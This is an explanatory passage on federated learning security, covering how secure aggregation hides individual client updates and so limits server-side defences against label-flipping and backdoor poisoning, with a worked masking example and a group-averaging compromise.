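Most of these filters conflict with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two honest clients each have a value of 1 for some parameter and an attacker has −5. After masking, they might send 41, −25 and −19. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the server gets the correct sum of −3, but it can't tell which client lowered it.

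Krum, FoolsGold, LFighter, FLAME and FLTrust all need to compare separate updates. The median and the trimmed mean never label a client as malicious, but they also need separate updates because the server can't calculate either from a sum of the updates.

Showing the server those updates puts clients' privacy at risk. Li and colleagues warn that a curious or hijacked server could infer sensitive information from them. *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes a backdoor defence based on clients' feedback, lists as a weakness of defences that give the server access to local models that the server can infer clients' data. The output layer is especially revealing, since the changes that expose a label flipper also indicate which classes a client holds.

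Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, leaves more options against backdoors than against label flipping. Clients could prove that they clipped their updates, and FLIP, FedBAP and FLAIN work on clients' own training or on the finished model. None of these does much about label flipping when the malicious updates are of ordinary length. A server with clean images could still notice the damage, but it couldn't remove only the malicious updates.

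A compromise would be to hide updates within small groups and let the server compare the groups' averages, but this makes attackers harder to detect. In the original dog example, averaging one attacker's update with those of four honest clients reduces a label flipper's angle from 154 degrees to 41, and an early backdoor's from 41 degrees to about 3. The server might still pick out the label flipper's group, but it would have to reject the four honest clients too.
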